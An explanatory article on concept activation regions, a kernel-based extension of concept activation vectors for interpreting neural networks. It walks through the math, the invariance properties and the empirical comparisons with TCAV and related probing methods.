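# Concept Activation Regions: explaining neural networks with concepts that need not lie along one direction

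## Concept activation vectors and the assumption of a single direction

Concept activation regions (CARs) are used to test whether, and where, a trained neural network represents a concept a person has chosen, such as stripes in a photograph. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) proposed them in *Concept Activation Regions* as a generalisation of the older concept activation vector (CAV), which represents each concept as one direction in the space of the network's internal values. Both tools belong to explainable AI, which tries to explain the outputs of models with too many parameters for anyone to read.

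Much of that field works with input features. A saliency map, for instance, scores each pixel of a picture by how much a small change to it would change the output. If the map highlights a cat's ears, the user learns that the output is sensitive to that area but has to guess what about the ears matters. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, wanted to explain networks in the user's own vocabulary, for example by measuring how much stripes matter when a network labels a picture "zebra". They also wanted the explanations to be post hoc, meaning that they apply to an already trained network without altering it, and to cover concepts that nobody had in mind during training.

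### How a concept becomes a vector

A neural network computes its output in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A hidden layer divides the network into two parts. The first part, g, maps an input x to the numbers that the layer produces, h = g(x). The second part, l, maps h to the output, so the whole network is l(g(x)) and the input affects the output only through h. If h contains d numbers, it is a point in a d-dimensional space called the latent space.

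The user defines a concept with two sets of examples, positives that show it and negatives that do not. For stripes, the positives might be photographs of striped objects and the negatives random photographs. The examples need not come from the network's training data, and Kim and colleagues used only 30 images from a search engine in some experiments.

Now pass both sets through g and fit a linear classifier to the resulting points. That means finding a vector w and a number b such that

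w · h + b > 0 for the positives, and w · h + b < 0 for the negatives.

The points where w · h + b equals zero form a flat boundary called a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. The CAV is the vector w, which is perpendicular to this boundary and points toward the positives' side. Moving a latent point along w is meant to represent adding more of the concept.

The next step brings in the output. Write lₖ(h) for the network's output for class k, and ∇lₖ for its gradient, the list of rates at which that output changes with each latent coordinate. The sensitivity of class k to the concept, at input x, is

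Sₖ(x) = w · ∇lₖ(g(x)).

A positive value means that a small step along the CAV raises the output for class k. (Kim and colleagues take lₖ to be the raw class score, or logit; Crabbé and van der Schaar take it to be the predicted probability.) The TCAV score, short for "testing with CAVs", is then a simple count:

TCAV score = (inputs of class k with Sₖ(x) > 0) / (all inputs of class k).

A score of 0.9 for stripes and zebras means that a step towards stripes would raise the zebra output for nine in ten zebra pictures, but it does not measure the size of the increase. On two widely used image classifiers, Kim and colleagues found the expected associations, such as red with fire engines and stripes with zebras.

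The procedure yields two measurements that are easy to confuse. The linear classifier's accuracy on fresh examples is evidence of whether the latent space contains the concept, while the TCAV score is evidence of whether the output depends on it. Suppose one latent coordinate records whether a photograph shows a night scene, and l gives that coordinate zero weight. A linear classifier will pick out night scenes perfectly, but the sensitivity is zero for every input. The TCAV score is then also 0, the same as for a concept that lowered the output for every input.

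A linear classifier returns some w for any two sets of images, including two random ones. Kim and colleagues therefore refit the CAV many times, typically 500, against new batches of random negatives, and keep a concept only if a t-test shows that its scores differ from 0.5.

*On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) examines this variation between runs. It proves that the variance of a CAV falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random negatives, but finds that the variance of the TCAV score often stops falling because sensitivities near zero keep changing sign. A user may get a score of 0.7 on one run and 0.5 on another. The paper recommends averaging several runs, whereas *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the hard count of signs with a smooth one and using all the examples to train a single CAV. Neither method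 determines which negatives or which layer to use, and scores can depend strongly on both. *Concept Activation Vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) argues this for the negatives, and *GCAV* (2025) reports it for the layers.

### Four animals and no line

Everything above depends on w, which in its strict sense exists only if a flat boundary can separate the positives from the negatives. In practice, people accept imperfect separation. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) reports that the linear classifiers behind CAVs typically reach 80 to 95 per cent accuracy, so the working assumption is that a flat boundary separates the examples well enough for its normal to be meaningful.

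A boundary that separates examples well may still have a normal that points away from the concept's true direction. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) inserted artificial concepts into images, such as timestamps on photographs of skin lesions, to compare the latent points of the same picture with and without the concept. The standard CAV separated the two groups better than the difference between their averages did, but it was less accurately aligned with the true shift caused by adding the concept. A linear classifier uses any signal that helps it separate the groups, including signals unrelated to the concept.

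Crabbé and van der Schaar question the more basic expectation that the boundary will be flat. Training adjusts g and l until l can separate the classes, without using concept labels. In many classifiers the last step is linear, so successful training forces g to place the classes where flat boundaries separate them, but it doesn't force g to do the same for concepts.

"Concept Activation Regions" gives the example of a classifier for tigers, zebras, lions and cows, which is easy to check with coordinates. Suppose the latent space has two dimensions, with tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). The output layer scores each class by the dot product of the latent point with that class's position.

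| Input | Latent point | Striped | Tiger score | Zebra score | Lion score | Cow score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | (1, 1) | yes | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Zebra | (−1, −1) | yes | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Lion | (1, −1) | no | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Cow | (−1, 1) | no | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

The network gives the correct class the highest score for every animal, so it classifies them all correctly. The softmax function, which converts scores into probabilities, gives the correct class a probability of about 78 per cent in each row, and larger weights would bring that as close to 100 per cent as we like.

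If a line had the striped animals on its positive side and the others on its negative side, we would have w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 for the tiger and −w₁ − w₂ + b > 0 for the zebra. Adding these gives 2b > 0. We would also have w₁ − w₂ + b < 0 for the lion and −w₁ + w₂ + b < 0 for the cow, which add up to 2b < 0. Since b cannot be both positive and negative, no such line exists.

Computing a CAV by subtracting averages gives the zero vector here, because the striped and the unstriped points both average to (0, 0). A line can classify at most three of the four groups correctly. For instance, w = (1, 1) and b = −1 puts the tigers on one side and the other three groups on the other. With that w, the sensitivity of the tiger score is (1, 1) · (1, 1) = 2 and that of the zebra score is −2, so the TCAV score for stripes is 1 for tigers and 0 for zebras. A line that separates the zebras from the rest is equally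 accurate, but gives 0 for tigers and 1 for zebras. A user might well conclude that the network had not learned about stripes at all, even though its latent space keeps striped and unstriped animals in separate regions.

The objection is weaker in a real layer than a two-dimensional example suggests. In 99 or more dimensions, a flat boundary can separate 100 points in general position however they are labelled. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) used 50 positive and 50 negative examples in a late layer of an image classifier, and a linear classifier separated the training examples perfectly for all 148 concepts they tried. A separating boundary therefore usually exists in a wide layer, but it may fit the training examples only because the layer has so many dimensions, and do much worse on new ones. In their study, accuracy on new examples averaged 81 per cent.

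### Changing the network, or changing the assumption

Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) raised this objection before CARs, in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*. They argued that there is no reason to expect each concept to occupy one easily classified part of a latent space, because latent spaces are not built that way. They proposed replacing a batch-normalisation layer, a standard component that rescales activations, with a concept-whitening module. The module removes the correlations between latent coordinates and then rotates the space so that each chosen concept lies along its own axis. A pretrained network needs about one further pass through its training data to adapt.

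Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) go further in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. They resize one layer to have a single unit per concept, train those units on concept labels, and compute the output from them alone. A radiologist can then correct a wrongly predicted bone spur and see how the predicted severity of arthritis changes. Their results also give the objection some support. On photographs of birds, linear classifiers fitted to an ordinary network got attributes such as wing colour wrong 9.3 per cent of the time, compared with 3.1 to 3.4 per cent for the bottleneck models. This support is limited because the high linear error could mean either that the ordinary network represents an attribute in a curved arrangement or that it has discarded the attribute altogether.

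With both remedies, the explanation is no longer post hoc. It describes a modified network, so the user learns little about the one already in use. The concepts must also be chosen before the new training begins, but Crabbé and van der Schaar point out that people may not know in advance which concepts matter for a poorly understood task.

They leave the network alone and weaken the assumption instead. Their replacement, concept smoothness, adapts an idea from semi-supervised learning, which trains models on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. A latent space is smooth with respect to a concept if one can divide it into two parts that meet two conditions:

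- Far more positives than negatives fall in the first part, and far more negatives than positives in the second.
- Two points that lie close together in a dense region of the space fall in the same part.

The first part is the concept activation region. Crabbé and van der Schaar define "close" and "dense" with a kernel, a function that scores how near two points are to each other.

Linear separability is a special case. If a flat boundary separates the concept sets, the region can be everything on its positive side. All the positives are then inside and all the negatives outside, which is more than the first condition requires. The second condition also holds, because two finite sets on opposite sides of a flat boundary always have some gap between them, and any two examples closer together than that gap must have the same concept label.

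The converse is false, as the four animals show. A disc of radius 1 around the tigers and another around the zebras together form the region for stripes. Wherever there are animals, those near each other are either all striped or all unstriped, yet no line separates the striped animals from the unstriped ones. A tiger is 2 units from a lion and about 2.83 from a zebra, so the two striped species are further from each other than from the unstriped ones. Smoothness allows this because it requires only that nearby examples have the same label, not that all the positive examples be near each other.

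A weaker assumption is also easier to satisfy by accident. Drawing a tiny disc around every positive example would meet the first condition for any labelling, so a region should be trusted only if it correctly sorts examples that weren't used to fit it. Even that test may not show that the region captures the concept itself. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained a linear classifier for a concept such as "horse", collected horse-free pictures that it misclassified as horses, and trained a second classifier with those false alarms as its only positives. On new pictures, classifiers of the second sort averaged 74 per cent accuracy at detecting the real concept, compared with 81 for the ordinary ones and 50 for guessing. Because the first classifier selected the false alarms, some information about horses may have leaked through that selection. But much of the accuracy probably comes from whatever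 tends to appear alongside a horse, and a curved boundary fitted to the same photographs could pick up those surroundings just as easily.

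## Fitting a region and what leaves it unchanged

Fitting a region starts with a formula for the kernel κ, which gives any two latent points a closeness score of zero or more. Crabbé and van der Schaar mostly use the Gaussian kernel,

κ(h₁, h₂) = exp(−γ‖h₁ − h₂‖²),

where ‖h₁ − h₂‖ is the straight-line distance between the points. A point scores 1 against itself, and the score falls towards 0 with distance. The positive number γ sets how quickly it falls. A large γ gives a narrow kernel, for which only very near points count as close.

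Now write p₁, …, p_N for the latent points of the positives and n₁, …, n_N for those of the negatives. The concept density at a point h is

ρ(h) = (1/N) Σᵢ κ(h, pᵢ) − (1/N) Σᵢ κ(h, nᵢ),

which is the average closeness of h to the positives minus its average closeness to the negatives.

With one example of each of the four animals and γ = 1, the tiger at (1, 1) has a kernel value of 1 with itself, exp(−8) ≈ 0.0003 with the zebra, and exp(−4) ≈ 0.018 with both the lion and the cow. The density at the tiger is (1 + 0.0003)/2 − (0.018 + 0.018)/2 ≈ 0.48. It is also about 0.48 at the zebra, and about −0.48 at the lion and the cow. The density is 0 at the centre, (0, 0), because all four animals are equally far away.

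In this example the density also factorises. At a point (x, y) it equals

½ · [exp(−(x−1)²) − exp(−(x+1)²)] · [exp(−(y−1)²) − exp(−(y+1)²)].

Each bracket has the same sign as its coordinate, so the density is positive wherever x and y have the same sign. These points make up the upper right and lower left quarters of the plane, one containing the tiger and the other the zebra.

The size of the density matters as well as its sign. At (5, 5) it is positive but only about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵, because no examples are nearby. A density close to zero can therefore mean either that the positive and negative examples balance, as at the centre, or that the point is far from all of them.

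### From the density to a classifier

The simplest region would be the set of points with positive density. Statisticians call this rule a Parzen window classifier. Its drawback is cost, since every new point needs a kernel score against every example, or 400 scores for two sets of 200. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore define the region with a support vector classifier (SVC), which puts a point h inside the region if

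Σᵢ αᵢ κ(h, pᵢ) − Σᵢ α′ᵢ κ(h, nᵢ) + β > 0.

The density gives every example the weight 1/N, whereas the SVC chooses the weights αᵢ and α′ᵢ. They must be zero or more, and the positives' weights must add up to the same total as the negatives'. Within those limits, the fitting procedure maximises

(sum of all weights) − ½ Σ (± weight × weight × kernel score),

where the second sum runs over all pairs of examples, with a plus sign for two examples from the same set and a minus sign for two from opposite sets. Examples far inside their own side usually end up with weight zero and drop out of the formula. The ones that remain, mostly near the boundary, are the support vectors. As the documentation of scikit-learn, the Python library that Crabbé and van der Schaar used, points out, this also saves memory.

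With four animals the SVC saves nothing, because by symmetry all four get the same weight. β is also 0, so the SVC gives the same two quarters as the density. On larger sets the two can differ on points near the boundary, because only the SVC's weights are fitted to separate the examples.

*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) places CARs in a wider family of methods that use probes, which are classifiers trained on latent points to find out what information they hold. TCAV uses an affine probe, which has a flat boundary, and CARs extend the idea to nonlinear probes. The nonlinearity comes from the kernel κ, and if κ is the dot product h₁ · h₂, the same SVC draws a flat boundary.

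Crabbé and van der Schaar tried several kernels on MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits, with concepts such as "contains a loop". The Matérn kernel, a relative of the Gaussian that allows rougher boundaries, classified the training examples perfectly, but the Gaussian did best on examples held out from training. The Matérn kernel had overfitted, a mild case of drawing a tiny disc around every positive example, so they recommend choosing the kernel by its accuracy on held-out examples.

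They also varied the size of the concept sets. Accuracy on the digits levelled off at about 200 examples per set, so they advise collecting examples until accuracy levels off. That is many more than the 30 images that were sometimes enough for Kim and colleagues, even though the digits are an easy case, with a small network and simple shapes.

For a larger network, trained to recognise bird species, the researchers searched for the best kernel type, width and error penalty for each concept. The tuned and untuned classifiers both averaged 93 per cent accuracy in the network's penultimate layer. This is somewhat surprising, because the layer has 2,048 units and each classifier had only 400 training examples. According to scikit-learn's documentation, the kernel and the penalty are crucial for avoiding overfitting when dimensions far outnumber examples.

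### The isometry theorem

The numbering of the units in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, exchanges two coordinates of every latent point but doesn't change the function the network computes, so we would expect an explanation to stay the same.

Swapping coordinates is an example of an isometry, a map τ that preserves all distances:

‖τ(h₁) − τ(h₂)‖ = ‖h₁ − h₂‖ for every pair of points.

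Isometries are maps that preserve distances, such as rotations, reflections and shifts. If we apply an invertible isometry τ to the latent space right after g and undo it just before l, the output for an input x is l(τ⁻¹(τ(g(x)))) = l(g(x)), so the network's function is unchanged. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that all CAR explanations also stay the same if the kernel is radial, meaning that it depends only on the distance between its two points.

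The map τ preserves distances, so it also preserves kernel scores: κ(τ(h₁), τ(h₂)) = κ(h₁, h₂) for every pair of points. The density at an input depends on the kernel scores between that input and the concept examples, so it does not change either.

For the SVC one has to refit the classifier in the moved space and show that nothing changes. The quantity to maximise contains the weights and the kernel scores between concept examples, but no other information about where the points lie. The constraints contain only the weights. The refit is therefore the same optimisation problem and has the same solution. The formula for β uses only the weights and the kernel scores, so β stays too, and every input falls on the same side of the boundary as before. (The published proof puts no upper limit on the weights. The scikit-learn classifier does, but the limit doesn't depend on the positions of the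 points, so the argument still works.)

The TCAR score, the share of a class's examples that fall inside the region, is computed from the SVC, and the feature importance scores are computed from the density, so both are unchanged.

### How far the theorem reaches

A linear SVC has the same property as long as it includes the bias term b, so the property is not an advantage over CAVs taken from such a classifier. This covers the original method, since Kim and colleagues took their CAVs from linear SVCs, according to *FastCAV* (2025).

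A linear SVC minimises ½‖w‖² plus a penalty for examples that lie on the wrong side of the boundary or too near it. The penalty depends on each point only through w · h + b. Every isometry of an ordinary latent space has the form h′ = Rh + t, where R is a rotation or reflection and t is a fixed shift. Set w′ = Rw and b′ = b − w′ · t. Since R preserves lengths and dot products,

w′ · h′ + b′ = (Rw) · (Rh) + w′ · t + b − w′ · t = w · h + b, and ‖w′‖ = ‖w‖.

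Every boundary in the old space therefore has a counterpart in the new one with the same objective value, so the best boundary in the old space maps to the best in the new one. R rotates both the CAV and the gradient of the network's output, which leaves their dot product unchanged. The TCAV score is therefore unchanged too, so the theorem alone is not a reason to prefer regions to vectors.

In their own comparisons, Crabbé and van der Schaar fitted the linear classifier by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts w after each example by an amount that depends on the example's coordinates. A shift changes those amounts, so a run that stops short of the optimum may end at a different boundary. This small complication comes from the fitting procedure, and running it to the optimum could remove it.

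Networks also have symmetries that the theorem does not cover. Many hidden units are ReLUs, which output max(0, z) for a weighted sum z of their inputs. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number a, and dividing its outgoing weights by a, leaves the network's output the same for every input, because max(0, az) = a · max(0, z). But the unit's latent coordinate becomes a times as large, so distances in the latent space change.

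The effect on a region can be severe. Shift the four animals by (1, 1), so that all coordinates are zero or more, as ReLU outputs must be. The tiger is now at (2, 2), the zebra at (0, 0), the lion at (2, 0) and the cow at (0, 2). A shift is an isometry, so the tiger's density is still 0.48. Then rescale the first unit with a = 0.1. The tiger moves to (0.2, 2), only 0.2 from the cow, and its density drops to

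½ · (1 − exp(−0.04)) · (1 − exp(−4)) ≈ 0.02.

After the rescaling, a kernel of this width can barely distinguish tigers from cows, although the network distinguishes them as well as before. The rescaling affects linear classifiers less. A separating boundary still has a counterpart afterwards, but training may produce a different boundary from that counterpart because it penalizes the length of w.

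The theorem also assumes that γ stays fixed, and with the usual software it doesn't. The documentation of scikit-learn's *SVC* gives the default as

γ = 1 / (number of dimensions × variance of all entries),

where the variance lumps together every coordinate of every training point. Take the two points (0, 0) and (2, 0). Their four entries are 0, 0, 2 and 0, with variance 0.75, so γ = 1/(2 × 0.75) ≈ 0.67. Shift both points by (0, 1). The entries are now 0, 1, 2 and 1, with variance 0.5, so γ = 1. The points are still 2 apart, but their kernel score has fallen from 0.07 to 0.02.

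This rule has been the default since version 0.22 of the library. Crabbé and van der Schaar fitted the SVCs in their experiments with default settings, so those regions almost certainly lack the exact invariance that the paper proves. For the density used in feature importance, they choose γ in 1,000 trials, looking for the value at which the sign of the density separates the concept sets most accurately. An isometry leaves that accuracy unchanged for every γ, so a search with the same random draws ends at the same value and the density keeps its invariance.

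The user can easily repair the SVC by first subtracting from each coordinate its mean over the concept examples. The entries then average zero, and their variance depends only on the points' distances from their common centre, which isometries preserve. In the example, γ is then 1 both before and after the shift. Also dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation would undo the ReLU rescaling, but it would make the region depend on rotations, so the user has to decide which symmetry matters more.

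### When the input moves instead

A recording of a heartbeat that starts slightly later still shows the same heartbeat, and a molecule is the same whichever atom a chemist numbers first. Engineers often build networks whose predictions ignore such changes. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, asked whether the explanations of those networks ignore them too. Concept classifiers were one of the three kinds of explanation they tested, with these inputs and networks:

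| Inputs | Change to the input | Network | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeats, 187 time steps each | Shift in time, with the end wrapping round to the start | Convolutional | Four categories of abnormal beat |
| Molecules, as graphs of atoms | Renumbering the atoms | Graph neural network | Four chemical groups associated with mutations |
| 3D objects, as clouds of 1,000 points | Reordering the points | Deep Set | Foot, container, box shape, elongated |
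| Small pictures of clothes | Shift across a padded frame | Convolutional | Top, shoe |
| Two collections of object photographs | Quarter turns and reflections | Wide residual network | Vehicles, among others |

The first four networks ignore the changes exactly, while the residual networks do so only approximately.

For an input x, let e(x) be the list of yes-or-no answers that the concept classifiers give. The invariance score compares this list with the answers for each transformed version of x:

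Inv(e, x) = average, over all transformations s, of the share of concepts on which e(s(x)) and e(x) agree.

A score of 1 means no transformation changes any answer. If there are four concepts, and half the transformations each flip one answer while the rest flip none, the score is 0.875. The point clouds have too many orderings to try them all, so the study sampled 50 for each of 1,000 test objects. The chance that the resulting average score is off by more than 0.02 is less than one in 10,000, according to a standard probability bound.

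The results depended on the layer. In the heartbeat network, the last convolutional layer produces 128 numbers for each of the 187 time steps, or 23,936 in all. If the heartbeat shifts by five steps, these numbers also shift by five steps, so the layer is equivariant. The network then averages each of the 128 numbers over time and computes 32 new numbers from the averages. These 32 numbers do not change when the heartbeat shifts, so that layer is invariant.

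Crabbé and van der Schaar found that both CAV and CAR classifiers were reliably invariant only on invariant layers. Invariance on those layers is guaranteed, because a classifier's output can't change if the latent point doesn't. The informative result is that both kinds failed to be reliably invariant on equivariant layers, but it comes from fewer networks than the table lists. The molecule network could be tested only on its invariant layer, because the size of its equivariant layer varies with the number of atoms.

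The isometry theorem does not rule out the failures, because it covers isometries applied to the whole latent space, including the concept sets. Shifting a heartbeat only reorders the coordinates in the equivariant layer, which is an isometry, but here it is applied to the test point alone.

A layer with two numbers, one for each of two time steps, shows the difference. Suppose the only positive example has its beat early, at (1, 0), and the only negative has its beat late, at (0, 1). With γ = 1, a test point at (1, 0) has density 1 − exp(−2) ≈ 0.86. If the test heartbeat shifts by one step, its latent point moves to (0, 1), where the density is −0.86. If the two examples shift as well, the density stays at 0.86. The classifier has learned the timing of the beats in the concept sets, which is unrelated to the concept.

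The simplest way to get invariant explanations is to fit concept classifiers on an invariant layer. For users who need an earlier layer, the 2023 study proposes averaging e(s(x)) over all transformations s. This average is exactly invariant because transforming the input only reorders the terms. On the heartbeat and clothing datasets, the invariance score rose steadily as more transformations were averaged and reached 1 when all were included.

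The score rose faster for CARs than for CAVs, which suggests that invariance is easier to obtain for regions. But the comparison was uneven because, to save running time, the CAR classifiers used only the ten directions along which the latent points varied most, while the CAV classifiers used every coordinate. This reduction alone may have removed some of the timing information, so it's hard to attribute the faster rise to the kernel.

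Averaging also turns the answer into the share of transformed copies in which the classifier detects the concept, so a classifier whose answers change with timing could still give a stable average of 0.5. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore prefer explanations that are invariant by design, but neither CAVs nor CARs are.

A user could also put every shifted copy of every example into the concept sets. Shifting the test point would then only reorder the terms of the density, so the region would be insensitive to timing from the start. The extra computation would move to the fitting stage. With 187 possible shifts, 200 heartbeats become 37,400 training points, and according to scikit-learn's documentation, fitting an SVC may be impractical beyond tens of thousands.

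## Explanations drawn from a region, compared with those from vectors

An explanation drawn from a region can only be as good as the region, so Crabbé and van der Schaar first measured how well regions classify new examples. They used three networks. The first classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, the second classifies heartbeats from electrocardiograms (ECGs) as normal or abnormal, and the third, a large image classifier called Inception-v3, identifies the species in CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. The concepts were four features of a digit's shape (loop, vertical line, horizontal line, curvature), four categories of abnormal heartbeat, and 112 visible attributes of birds, such as wing colour.

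For each concept, *Concept Activation Regions* compares a support vector classifier with a Gaussian kernel to a linear classifier in several layers of each network. Both were fitted to 200 examples with the concept and 200 without it, then tested on 100 new examples. The kernel classifier was clearly more accurate, and the difference grew in layers closer to the output.

They explain the growing gap with Cover's theorem, a 1965 result on how many labellings of a set of points a flat boundary can reproduce. In a wide enough layer it can reproduce them all, but for N points in general position in d dimensions, the share falls to half when N is 2(d + 1) and to almost none when N is much larger. Deeper layers usually have fewer dimensions. The digit network's layers shrink from 2,304 numbers to 512, then 10, then 5, and at 5 there are 80 times as many training examples as dimensions.

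This explanation fits the digits better than the birds. Inception's last hidden layer has about five times as many units as there are training examples, so a flat boundary can normally separate the examples whatever their labels. If the linear classifier does worse on the birds, either its boundary fails on new examples or training stopped too early, and Cover's theorem applies to neither problem.

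The size of the gap also depends on the network. In ResNet-50, another image classifier with a last hidden layer as wide as Inception's, assuming a flat boundary lowers accuracy very little. Kernel classifiers averaged 89 per cent there and linear ones 87, each plus or minus one point, whereas kernel classifiers reached 93 per cent in Inception.

### What a flexible classifier can learn by itself

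A flexible classifier might also learn to detect a concept that the network does not represent. If g did nothing, the latent points would just be the raw pixels. SVCs can learn to recognize handwritten digits from raw pixels, so one could presumably learn to detect loops there too, and we could infer nothing about the network from its accuracy.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this problem in a language model. They trained probes to recover each word's part of speech from the model's vector for it. In a control task, they instead gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same in every sentence. The model cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can only get them right by memorising each word's label.

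A probe with one hidden layer got 97.3 per cent of the real parts of speech right, but also 92.8 per cent of the random ones. A linear probe scored 97.2 and 71.2 per cent. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. It was 4.5 points for the probe with a hidden layer and 26 for the linear one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as a way to judge probes.

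*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises this measure, pointing out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but has only one label in a control task, so the best strategy for that task is pure memorisation. Low selectivity therefore shows only that a probe could have memorised its answers.

Crabbé and van der Schaar used a different check, a permutation test that Schrouff, Baur and colleagues proposed in *Best of both worlds* (2021). The test repeatedly shuffles the concept labels among the examples, refits the classifier and measures its accuracy on held-out examples. A concept passes if the shuffled labels rarely give accuracy as high as the real ones. Every concept passed in every layer, except for some bird attributes in the two earliest Inception layers.

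This test rules out luck, but it hardly addresses the objection about flexibility. Shuffled labels have no connection with the pictures, so even a very flexible classifier would do no better than chance on new examples. An SVC fitted to raw pixels could easily pass the test. Hewitt and Liang's control is stricter because each word keeps its random label, so a probe can apply what it has memorised to new sentences.

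*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) combines the two controls when probing language models' internal states at successive positions in a chain of reasoning. One control assigns the same random label to all states at a position, to measure how much a probe could gain just by recognising the position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, to check that the probe can tell those states apart.

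A similar control for MNIST would give each of the ten digits a random label. Crabbé and van der Schaar also assigned the real concepts by digit, so "loop" applies to every picture of a 0, 2, 6, 8 or 9. A network that classifies digits accurately tends to put each digit in its own cluster, and a kernel classifier can then pick out any group of digits, even a meaningless one such as 1, 2, 3 and 8. If the classifier picked out meaningless groups as accurately as it picks out loops, its accuracy on loops would show only that the network separates the digits.

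They did not run this control. The bird attributes have the same weakness, because the labelling procedure from Koh and colleagues uses a majority vote to give all birds of a species the same attributes.

### How often a class falls inside a region

The TCAR score, which relates a concept to a class, is the share of the class's examples that fall inside the concept's region. In the example with four animals, the TCAR score for stripes is 1 for tigers and zebras and 0 for lions and cows. The TCAV scores, by contrast, depended on which of two equally accurate lines we chose.

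Crabbé and van der Schaar computed both scores for every pair of class and concept in each network's last hidden layer. They then correlated each score with the share of examples in the class that show the concept, according to human labels.

| Data | Correlation of TCAR with true share | Correlation of TCAV with true share |
|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats (ECG) | 0.99 | 0.74 |
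| Birds (CUB) | 0.86 | 0.52 |

TCAV, for example, associated American crows with yellow wings and failed to associate the digit 2 with curvature. Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that TCAR scores reflect the association between classes and concepts more accurately than TCAV scores do, and that the networks learned the concepts even though the TCAV results suggest otherwise.

But TCAR estimates how often a concept occurs in a class, while TCAV measures whether a step towards the concept would raise the output. If we replace l with a constant, the network gives the same output for every input. The TCAR scores don't change, because they depend only on g and the class labels. Every sensitivity becomes zero, as with the night scenes that l ignored, and so does every TCAV score. The benchmark compares both scores with how often the concept occurs, so it favours TCAR.

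It is also a lenient test of that. Suppose the region contains a share t of the examples that show the concept and a share f of those that do not, and that these shares are the same in every class and for every concept. If a share p of a class shows the concept, the expected TCAR score is

tp + f(1 − p) = f + (t − f)p.

This is a straight line in p, so its correlation with p is exactly 1 whenever t is greater than f. Even regions that contained 60 per cent of the positives and 40 per cent of the negatives would give a correlation of 1. The correlation falls only if the error rates differ between classes or concepts, or if small classes add chance variation to the scores.

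A perfect measure of sensitivity could do badly on the benchmark. If nearly all photographs of gulls contained water but a network identified gulls by their beaks alone, the TCAR score for water would be close to 1. A correct measure of sensitivity would show no effect, which would count as an error.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, deliberately created a case like this. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so that tense could not help. Probes still recovered the tense of new sentences with about 80 per cent accuracy, almost as well as from networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of this information probably came from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with. When networks started from random vectors instead, accuracy was only 60 to 63 per cent, compared with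 50 per cent for guessing.

TCAV is not a reliable measure of sensitivity either. Schrouff and colleagues trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. The bars were red or green regardless of orientation, so colour could not have helped the network, which classified every test picture correctly. TCAV still found a significant effect of colour in two of the three layers. The sensitivities to colour were smaller than those to orientation, but TCAV counts only their signs. TCAV's low correlations in the table may therefore come partly from poor estimates of sensitivity and partly from an unsuitable benchmark, and the experiment can't separate the two.

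### Returning to the output

Crabbé and van der Schaar do suggest a way to bring the output back. The gradient of the concept density, ∇ρ, points in the direction in which the density rises fastest, so it can serve as a local concept vector that differs from point to point. The sensitivity becomes

Sₖ(x) = ∇ρ(g(x)) · ∇lₖ(g(x)).

If the kernel is the dot product, ∇ρ is the average of the positive examples minus the average of the negative examples. This vector is the same everywhere, so it is an ordinary CAV.

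For the four animals, with a Gaussian kernel and γ = 1, the gradient of the density at the tiger is about (0.036, 0.036). The gradient of the tiger score is (1, 1), so the sensitivity is about 0.07. By symmetry, the zebra score has the same sensitivity at the zebra. A single vector w cannot give both scores positive sensitivity, because w · (1, 1) and w · (−1, −1) have opposite signs or are both zero.

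This result depends on exactly where the tiger lies. The density peaks at about (1.03, 1.03). For a tiger slightly further out, at (1.1, 1.1), the gradient points back towards the peak, and the sensitivity is about −0.14. The local vector points to where the positives are densest, which need not be the direction of "more stripes". In a cluster of real examples, many points would lie beyond the peak, so a score that counts signs might be close to arbitrary. Crabbé and van der Schaar propose the local vector without testing it experimentally.

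Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, also give up the single direction, but they keep the link to the output. They fine-tune a copy of the network to predict the concept, which gives a smooth function c(h) that may be nonlinear. The shortest step that raises c by a small amount ε is ε∇c / ‖∇c‖². This step changes the output for class k by ε times

CG = ∇c(h) · ∇lₖ(h) / ‖∇c(h)‖².

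The concept gradient (CG) is the rate at which the output changes per unit of the concept. If the output l is constant, CG is zero. If the concept function c is linear, its gradient is a CAV, and CG has the same sign as the usual sensitivity.

The first test of CG used a small artificial problem where the true rates were known. The concepts were sine functions of the two inputs, and the output was a weighted sum of the concepts. CG's mean squared error was 0.0036, about a tenth of the 0.035 for CAVs in their best layer.

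Their main result is on the bird photographs. For each picture, they ranked the 112 attributes by importance and checked what share of the bird's actual attributes were in the top 30. With Inception-v3, the share was 98 per cent for CG and 73 per cent for TCAV. With ResNet-50, it was 98 and 61 per cent.

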